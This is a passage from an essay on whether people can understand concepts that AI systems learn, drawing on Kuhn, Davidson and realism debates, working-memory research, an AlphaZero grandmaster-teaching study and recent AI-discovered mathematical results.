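Feyerabend made a similar argument about temperature, the standard example of a natural latent. In classical thermodynamics, the definition of temperature implies that heat never flows from a colder body to a hotter one by itself. The theory that treats heat as molecular motion allows tiny, brief flows from colder to hotter, so none of its quantities has exactly the properties of classical temperature. Feyerabend's logic is right, but the theorem on natural latents allows for small errors, and most people who measure temperature can accept them too. Much of the dispute about translation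 is about whether a translation has to be exact.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, doubted that anyone can make sense of a set of concepts wholly unlike ours. He assumed that a set of concepts goes with a language, and that two languages share their concepts if someone can translate between them. He asked how we could know that a creature was using a language if we couldn't translate any of it.

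If the creature's language organises the world differently from ours, there must be several things for it to organise, just as organising a closet means arranging the shirts and shoes in it. If we can pick out those things too, we have a place to start translating.

Davidson argued that to say an alien's concepts fit the evidence is to say that its beliefs are largely true but untranslatable, because a theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory. He thought we have no grasp of truth in another language apart from translation. For example, to explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true, we translate it by saying in English that snow is white.

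Translation can also fail partially, when we can translate most of a language but not all of it. Suppose a ketch sails past, and a friend with good eyesight calls it a yawl, which also has two masts but in a different arrangement. The friend may have mistaken the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently. We can decide only by assuming that most of the friend's other beliefs are true, and even then the evidence may not settle whether we differ in our beliefs or in our concepts. Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from ours. He didn't conclude that everyone shares the same concepts, because he thought that claim made no more sense than its opposite.

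Davidson's argument works less well for machines. He had to ask whether a speaker's sentences were true, but we can often check whether a network succeeds without interpreting anything inside it. Researchers knew that networks could tell men's retinas from women's before anyone could name a feature the networks used. So it makes sense to call a network successful but not yet translated. Davidson's point still holds in a weaker form, because we can check these networks only where their outputs are in our terms, such as "male" and "female". We understand the inputs and outputs but not what happens between them, which is the kind of local failure he allowed.

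Davidson also considered a chain of translators, in which we could translate Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we couldn't translate Plutonian directly. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians really were translating. People who ask one AI system to explain another have the same problem. They can partly address it by testing whether the explanation lets them predict what the other system will do in new cases.

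### Learning without translating

Davidson remarked that Kuhn describes old theories brilliantly in modern language, which suggests that the theories are translatable after all. Kuhn answered that a historian who explains Aristotle is teaching the reader some of Aristotle's vocabulary, not translating it, just as children learn a first language with nothing to translate it into. Aristotle's word usually translated as "motion" also covers growth and other changes. Once readers learn to use it that way, passages that looked absurd begin to make sense.

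Kuhn agreed that anyone with enough imagination and effort can understand whatever another language expresses, but he denied that they can therefore translate it. He wrote that the process of learning the language "produces bilinguals, not translators", and bilinguals have to remember which vocabulary they are using. Kuhn's incommensurability is therefore no reason to think that any theory is beyond human reach. It suggests that we may have to learn a theory's concepts through practice instead of translating them into our own.

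In his account of this apprenticeship, students of mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, almost without definitions. They see the words applied to stretched springs, falling stones and sliding blocks of ice, alongside laws that use the same words. The grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's concepts similarly studied example positions rather than definitions.

Students can also learn the same vocabulary in different ways. One might learn what mass is from Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and then find out by observation that gravity is proportional to mass. Another might learn what mass is from the law of gravity and discover the second law by observation. Both would use the word in the same way and agree about every ordinary case. If the Moon's orbit then failed to match the predictions, the first student would be free to revise the law of gravity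 but would treat the second law as part of what "mass" means, while the other student would do the reverse.

A person could apply a machine's concept correctly to every new example in the tests described earlier and still disagree with the machine about what to give up when a prediction fails. Passing those tests therefore doesn't show that the two share the concept, because only surprising cases would reveal the difference.

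Theories can be compared without being translated. *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* argues that it is enough for their terms to refer to the same things, even if the terms differ in meaning. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's followers could both point at Mars and check who had predicted its position better. We could likewise find out that a machine's theory was better than ours before we understood it.

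### What survives when scientists replace a theory

The main argument for convergent realism is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. If nothing like electrons existed, it would be very strange for theories about electrons to predict experiments so well. Boyd added that scientists design their instruments and methods using current theories, and these methods would keep failing if the theories were not at least roughly true.

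Convergent realists also expect a new theory to explain why the old one worked. Galileo held that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. In Newton's theory, the acceleration decreases with distance from the Earth's centre, so Galileo's law is strictly false. But at the top of a 100-metre tower, the acceleration is only about 0.003% lower than at the ground. Newton's theory therefore shows why Galileo's law works near the ground and should fail at much greater heights.

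Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, argued that history doesn't support this picture, because many theories were successful even though their central terms, by our present account, referred to nothing. Chemists explained burning by the release of phlogiston, and physicists explained heat as a fluid called caloric. In the early nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration in the ether, an invisible medium that physicists no longer believe in. His theory implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd until François Arago looked and found it.

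A theory can also refer to something real and still be unsuccessful, as early atomic theories in chemistry were for a long time. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* concludes that neither reference nor approximate truth can explain a theory's success in the way realists hoped. If so, a machine's accurate predictions would not show that its central concepts refer to anything real. People might work hard to learn such a concept and then find that, like the ether, it refers to nothing.

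Realists have mostly replied that some parts of a theory are likelier to survive than others, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* places at the centre of the debate. John Wor­rall proposed in 1989 that the structure survives, meaning the equations that relate the quantities. Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, the strength of the reflected wave relative to the incoming one is

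sin(i − r) / sin(i + r),

where i is the angle at which the light arrives and r is the angle at which it continues inside the glass (ignoring the sign). For light arriving at 45° on ordinary glass, r is about 28° and the ratio is 0.30, so the glass reflects about 9% of the energy. James Clerk Maxwell's theory, in which light is a wave in electric and magnetic fields, gives exactly the same formula. Fresnel was wrong about what vibrates but right about how the vibrations are related.

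Worrall admitted that this example is unusually neat, and that old equations more often survive only as limiting cases, as Newton's do in relativity. The philosopher Kyle Stanford objected that realists use today's theory to decide which parts of the old theory were true, and then credit those same parts with the old theory's success. Physicists at the time could not have told which parts would last, and Maxwell, for example, had no doubt that space was full of ether.

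This makes it hard to know in advance which human concepts a machine will keep. Wentworth and Lorell suggest checking for natural latents, which is at least an attempt at a test that doesn't rely on hindsight. Surviving structure might also not be enough for translation, because a network can preserve all the relations between familiar quantities while storing only mixtures of them.

Stanford's argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) concerns theories that nobody has thought of. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of, which is good reasoning only if the true theory is among the candidates. Stanford argues that it repeatedly wasn't. For example, Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never considered that parents and children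 might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. His evidence fitted that idea equally well.

A machine that searched for theories without our habits might find some of these missing alternatives. Stanford's historical examples are good evidence that they exist, but people eventually thought of and understood every theory in those examples, as they did with the past successes of physics.

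### How to study a machine's theory

Suppose a network predicts some part of physics better than any human theory, and researchers want to know what it has learned. If its concepts differ from ours as Copernicus's differed from Ptolemy's in Kuhn's account, labeling its features with existing words should give labels that are right in most cases but wrong in scattered others, with no simple way to correct them in our own terms. Researchers would then make more progress by studying many of the network's predictions until they could anticipate new ones. They would have to learn a second vocabulary and keep it separate from their own.

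Convergent realists would begin with conditions where the human theory works well. If the network contains something like mass, one of its quantities should match our definition of mass more closely at lower speeds. Researchers could measure the difference and look for the speed at which it starts to grow, which is also where the human concept begins to fail.

Both approaches could succeed with the same network. In the mass example, the numbers match at low speeds, as convergent realists expect, but we can't tell from the match which of three quantities replaced Newton's. Someone has to learn relativity to see why there are three. Recovering our concepts as special cases would reassure us that a machine's theory was about the same world, but we would still have to learn its new concepts in some other way.

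### Networks that learn the same physics

In the history of science, no two groups of capable learners have developed physics entirely independently. Researchers can approximate this by training many networks on the same data. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) did so in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, using small networks that learned to predict how objects accelerate.

Physicists have two standard ways to derive motion from a single function of position x and velocity y. The Hamiltonian, H = T + V, adds kinetic energy T and potential energy V, while the Lagrangian, L = T − V, subtracts one from the other. Each has its own rule for calculating acceleration:

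- Hamiltonian: acceleration = −∂H/∂x
- Lagrangian: acceleration = (∂L/∂x − y ∂²L/∂x∂y) / (∂²L/∂y²)

For a weight on a spring (in suitable units), T is ½y² and V is ½x². Both rules give an acceleration of −x, so no data about the spring could favour one over the other.

Fu and colleagues let each network learn its own function for every physical system. A final layer, shared across systems, combined up to 172 terms built from the function and its derivatives, including those in both rules above. A network's "theory" was its functions and this layer's weights. The networks, or "scientists," differed only in their random starting values.

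A network trained only on the spring learned a messy theory in which 42 weights were significant, although one term would have been enough. Many of the terms rose and fell together, so they were much the same theory written in several ways. Training then expanded to include a pendulum, a body under gravity, a spring that obeys relativity and two invented systems, added one at a time. Some networks that had done well on earlier systems failed on a new one, while others that had failed recovered when trained on more systems. The average number of significant terms fell steadily as systems were added.

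The kind of theory also changed as the networks studied more systems. After studying only the spring, or the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks had a function in which the two energies had the same sign, as in a Hamiltonian. Once gravity was added, most had switched to opposite signs, as in a Lagrangian. On one of the invented systems, the Lagrangian rule explained 98% of the variation in the relevant terms of the successful networks, while the Hamiltonian rule explained 82%. For a double pendulum, the figures were 97% and 73%.

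Fu and colleagues conclude that two AI scientists do agree, with some caveats, but the caveats are large. The researchers supplied positions and velocities, which suit the Lagrangian, whereas the Hamiltonian rule generally needs momentum instead of velocity. They acknowledge that this makes the switch unsurprising. They also measured agreement by correlating the main pattern in each network's 172 terms with the main pattern in the other networks' terms. In the simpler systems, that pattern was mostly the true acceleration, so any networks that predicted well would have appeared to agree.

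The experiment also doesn't test incommensurability, because the networks were selecting between two theories that people already know how to translate. Physicists can turn a Lagrangian into a Hamiltonian with the standard formula H = py − L, where the momentum p is ∂L/∂y.

One result does resemble Kuhn's story about students. A network that learned the spring first kept relying on terms that contain x, apparently left over from that early training. When Fu and colleagues taught the harder systems first, the networks favoured different terms. Learners with the same design and the same eventual data can therefore differ because of the order in which they learned. The researchers suggest letting networks choose their own coordinates and comparing networks of different designs, which would be a much better test of whether independent learners settle on the same physics.

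## Whether human working memory sets a ceiling on what people can grasp

Someone who learns a theory through practice, as Kuhn describes, still has to think about several of its quantities together. Psychologists have found that people can relate only a few things in a single thought, and a machine's concept might depend on many more. This limit restricts what people can understand only if they can't work through a concept one part at a time.

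### How many variables fit in one thought

In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed that a thought becomes harder the more variables it relates in a single step. They called the number of variables the thought's relational complexity, and illustrated it with someone choosing a restaurant, where the restaurant counts as one of the variables.

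- Two variables: people with more money choose a more expensive restaurant.
- Three variables: people also spend more on important occasions, but importance makes more difference when they have plenty of money.
- Four variables: hunger makes people extravagant too, but only if they are not really poor.

A task is only as complex as its hardest step. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each is easy. "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has only nine words, but it is hard to understand because a reader has to work out who saw, who met and who slept at the same time.

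The amount of information in each item seems to matter much less than the number of items. The word "cat" conveys one bit if the only alternative was "dog" and five bits if there were 32 equally likely animals, but it takes up one place in memory either way. Halford and colleagues estimated that people can relate about four variables at once, with some variation. They based this partly on memory experiments, in which people tend to recall items in groups of about three and keep track of about four when scanning a display. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan similarly estimates that the central memory store of young adults holds three to five meaningful items. Halford and colleagues' inference depends on the assumption that each variable takes up one place in memory, which is plausible but not obvious, since storing four items is a different task from relating them.

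Statistical interactions test the limit more directly. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the other. If a fertiliser adds two tonnes of wheat per hectare in wet years and one tonne in dry years, there is a two-way interaction between fertiliser and rain. If rain makes this difference on clay but not on sand, the interaction is three-way because it also involves soil. When Halford and colleagues asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence, 10 said two-way, 14 said three-way and 6 said four-way.

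For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and three other psychologists had thirty academics study graphs of interactions between made-up variables and complete sentences describing what the graphs showed. The academics were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way ones. Their confidence also dropped as the interactions became more complex, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. The graphs displayed the data, so the main difficulty was probably relating the variables rather than remembering the numbers.

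The exact limit depends on whether the outcome counts as a variable. The 1998 paper includes the outcome, such as wheat yield, so in its terms a four-way interaction relates five variables. The limit is low by either count, even for these unusually well-educated participants.

### Ways round the limit

People understand many things that involve more than four variables, often by chunking, or treating several things as one unit. Velocity relates distance to time, but a driver reads it as a single number on a dial. Acceleration relates two velocities to a time, and force relates mass to acceleration. Written out in full, this definition of force involves seven quantities (the force, a mass, two distances and three times), but nobody has to relate more than four quantities in any one step.

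Chunking hides how the parts of a concept relate to each other. A driver who thinks of velocity as a number on a dial can't tell from that number how velocity would change if the distance doubled and the time halved. To work that out, the driver has to unpack velocity into distance and time again. Chunks also take practice to form, so they help experts much more than beginners.

Another way is to divide a task into steps and deal with them in order. Halford and colleagues discuss this puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find it frustrating, even though they know the days of the week, because they have to relate several parts of the question before they can see where to start. Notation makes the puzzle much easier. If t is today, then t − 2 + 5 is Friday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday.

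The hard part of the puzzle is planning the steps, and a teacher can do that for a student. Schools teach long multiplication because few children would invent it. Similarly, a machine that had found a good way to divide up a concept might teach the concept to people who could never have divided it up themselves.

Diagrams shift some of the processing to the visual system, which handles far more at once than deliberate reasoning does, though only for the kinds of input it is specialised for. For example, a person can see at a glance that one line on a graph is steeper than another. But the academics in the 2005 experiment had graphs and still failed on five-way interactions, so diagrams don't remove the limit.

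When none of these methods works, people tend to simplify the problem. Halford and colleagues compare this to analysing a three-factor experiment two factors at a time. Most of the conclusions will be right, but the analysis will miss anything that depends on all three. The University of Queensland warned that workers under time pressure may simplify a task in this way and make the wrong decision. Someone studying a machine's concept could likewise settle on a version that works in most cases and not notice what it leaves out.

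### Interactions that resist being taken apart

Halford and colleagues give a test for whether a relation is as complex as it looks. They split the relation into simpler ones, recombine them and check whether the result matches the original. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. We can record this in two lists, one of who played which game and the other of where each game took place. Combining the lists gives back the same three facts, so the relation is simpler than it looks.

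Now suppose Mark also played soccer at the school. The second list must then include soccer at the school, and combining the lists wrongly implies that John played soccer there. A third list of who played where doesn't help, because John did play at the school, just not soccer. Each fact therefore has to keep the person, the game and the place together.

Some relations fail this test but are still easy to work out in steps. Imagine a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of its 20 switches are up. If the switches are set at random, knowing the positions of any 19 gives no information about the lamp, so no smaller group of switches explains even part of its behaviour. But anyone can work out whether the lamp is on by checking the switches one by one and remembering only whether the number found up so far is odd or even.

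A second lamp shows how both chunking and taking steps can fail. Its 20 switches can be set in 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and someone has tossed a coin for each combination to decide whether the lamp will be on. After going through ten switches, a person still has to remember how every one of them was set, because each of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten almost certainly leads to a different pattern of results for the remaining ten. A person could look up any combination in a printed table, but could not replace the table with a rule.

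These lamps suggest that the number of variables in a machine's concept matters less than how they combine. If networks tell men's retinas from women's by adding up 80 or so weak differences, how much each one contributes doesn't depend on the others. Nobody could do the sum by eye, but a person could do it on paper and understand everything that went into it. The concept would be much harder to grasp if what one blood vessel indicated depended on dozens of others, with no short rule for how. Wentworth's argument that most influences fade with distance gives some reason to expect such dependencies to be uncommon in the physical world, but it doesn't rule them out.

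### Whether any concept is closed to people in principle

Fodor and McGinn thought that human minds might be unable to represent some concepts at all, but the limit on working memory is poor evidence for this. Halford and colleagues point out that one can rewrite any relation using only two-variable relations by giving each case its own name. For example, "John played tennis at the school" can be named event 1 and split into three relations: event 1 involved John, event 1 involved tennis, and event 1 involved the school. They don't think this explains how people cope with new problems, because someone has to relate all the variables to make up the names. Still, people with enough paper could use this method to write down a relation among any number of variables. So a low limit on working memory makes concepts unwieldy but doesn't make them inexpressible.

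The physicist David Deutsch goes further, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. His case rests partly on the universality of computation. A computer can build any calculation out of operations that each relate at most three variables, two inputs and an output. A person could carry out the same operations by hand, given enough time and paper. On this view, a superhuman mind could have more memory and speed than we do but no further kind of understanding, and people can use machines to add to their own memory and speed.

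Universality implies that people could follow every step of what a machine does, but not that they would understand it. Someone can have all of a neural network's arithmetic without understanding the network. Deutsch can fairly reply that he is talking about explanations, and that a list of arithmetical steps is not one. The lamp controlled by coin tosses is not a counterexample to his view either, because a mind with room for a million entries could predict the lamp without a printed table but would not know any explanation that we lack.

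A concept might follow a rule that is far shorter than a table of every case but has thousands of intermediate steps that mean nothing to people. People could use such a rule, and perhaps learn to trust it, without ever feeling that they see why it works. Whether this counts as a limit on understanding depends partly on what "understanding" means.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis avoid some of this difficulty by separating what a mind can do unaided from what minds can do with tools and with each other. The four-variable limit applies to unaided minds, so by itself it is little evidence of what science can achieve. Their examples, such as the discovery of the Higgs boson, work well because people can divide the problems. But dividing the work would not help a group understand an interaction that cannot be split, because no member's part would make sense without the other parts. Computers could still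 help the group use such an interaction without understanding it.

McGinn's conjecture that people understand things by breaking them into elements fits what psychologists have found about working memory, but it doesn't establish how many useful concepts can't be broken down this way. To find out, researchers have to take concepts from capable machines and try to teach them to people.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

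Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this with chess. McGrath and colleagues had found that AlphaZero's network contains many human chess concepts, so Schut and colleagues needed a way to find the ones humans don't already have.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the best continuation from a position with worse ones that AlphaZero had considered. They looked for a direction v in the network's activity that satisfied

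v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the best continuation and z⁻ is the activity along a worse one. In other words, the best plan had at least as much of whatever v represents as the worse plans did. (They also looked for things that the best plan avoided.) Of all the directions that met the condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero. To favour advanced ideas, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move.

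This produced a great many candidate concepts, which had to pass two filters:

- Teachability: the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this "student" on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- Novelty: they tried to rebuild each concept from the main patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's own games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

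Fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave were the grandmasters who studied the remaining concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 version of the paper, thanks them by name. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept before the lesson and four new ones after it. In the lesson, they saw the first puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

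| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One concept involved improving the position of one's pieces while exploiting small weaknesses. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero retreated the bishop to the same square, but only after using it to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king. That pawn move made possible a later queen sacrifice that would otherwise have lost the game. Human players already knew each of these ideas, but not the combination. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards.

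In chunking terms, these players already knew the pieces of the concept as units and had to learn a new relation between them. That may be why a handful of examples was enough. A beginner given the same puzzles would have had far too much to keep track of.

Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since results this mixed imply at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is weaker than reported. The experiment also had no comparison group, so some of the gain might have come from learning to expect strange moves in general, as the researchers acknowledge, although players at this level look for such moves anyway. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because they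 often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

It is also unclear exactly what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues admit they can't say precisely what the puzzles for a concept have in common from AlphaZero's perspective. The grandmasters may have acquired a feel for when to play such moves without anyone being able to state the principle.

The experiment shows that people can learn some concepts that a superhuman system has and they lack. Because of the teachability filter, it can't show how many such concepts people could never learn, and the 97.6% figure doesn't measure that either. Schut and colleagues expected many candidates to be familiar ideas or to fit only one position, and they link the figure to the requirement that the student begin by knowing little of the concept. The student was also another copy of AlphaZero's network, so a concept it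 learned easily might be hard for a person, and one it learned with difficulty might be easy.

One concept that a grandmaster failed to learn involved giving up material for space. The player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in another afterwards because the opponent could keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may be inherently difficult and take more examples to learn. To look for a real limit, researchers would have to give people a long course in concepts that passed the novelty filter but failed the teachability filter.

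### Checking a result and understanding it

People can be certain that a result is correct long before they understand it. In July 2026, for example, work by the AI system Claude Fable led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The conjecture was that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, then it never sends any two points to the same place, and a second polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample turns three numbers into three numbers. Anyone can check with school arithmetic that it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A somewhat longer calculation shows that it keeps neighbouring points apart. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced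 the map on July 20. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the same day, gives a computer-checked verification.

None of this explains why the map works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the bare formula looks like a "massive miracle". About 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, and the map has far fewer coefficients to adjust. But mathematicians had found a geometric explanation by the time Tao's post appeared on July 21, and Tao rewrote it using less advanced tools.

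The explanation starts from the multiplication of a linear expression by a quadratic one. For example, (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is such a product in three ways, because any of its three factors can serve as the linear one:

- (x − 1) times (x² − 5x + 6)
- (x − 2) times (x² − 4x + 3)
- (x − 3) times (x² − 3x + 2)

So multiplication sends three different pairs to the same cubic, but those pairs are well apart. As long as the linear and quadratic factors share no root, a small change to a pair can't turn one choice of linear factor into another, because it moves the roots only slightly. Nearby pairs therefore have different products even though some distant pairs have the same one, as the counterexample requires. The remaining step is to restrict the map to three dimensions so that its inputs correspond exactly to ordinary triples of numbers. Tao could verify by calculation that this works, but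 had no completely satisfying geometric explanation for it.

Tao's version is easier to follow because it divides the problem into three properties and builds towards each separately. With the original formula, the reader has to take in everything at once.

Researchers have done similar work on other results that AI systems found. ChatGPT 6 Astra disproved a conjecture in graph theory using an elaborate function, with no clear general technique. In *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026), researchers simplified the proof over many rounds until they had a general method and could write a short proof from scratch. They then gave the method to the model, which used it to find a stronger result. In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), researchers simplified an algorithm that Claude Opus 5.5 had discovered. Khanna, Putterman and Song did the same in *A Deterministic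 Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which solves a problem that had been open for decades. According to a November 2026 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, they credited AI with the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them.

These cases show that a machine's first account of an idea can be much more complicated than the idea itself, so a baffling first version doesn't mean people will never understand it. But the cases may be unrepresentative, because mathematicians are more likely to write up results they manage to simplify. Proofs also come divided into steps that people can check separately, whereas a network that classifies retinal images gives only its answer, and researchers have to find the steps themselves, if there are any that a person could follow.
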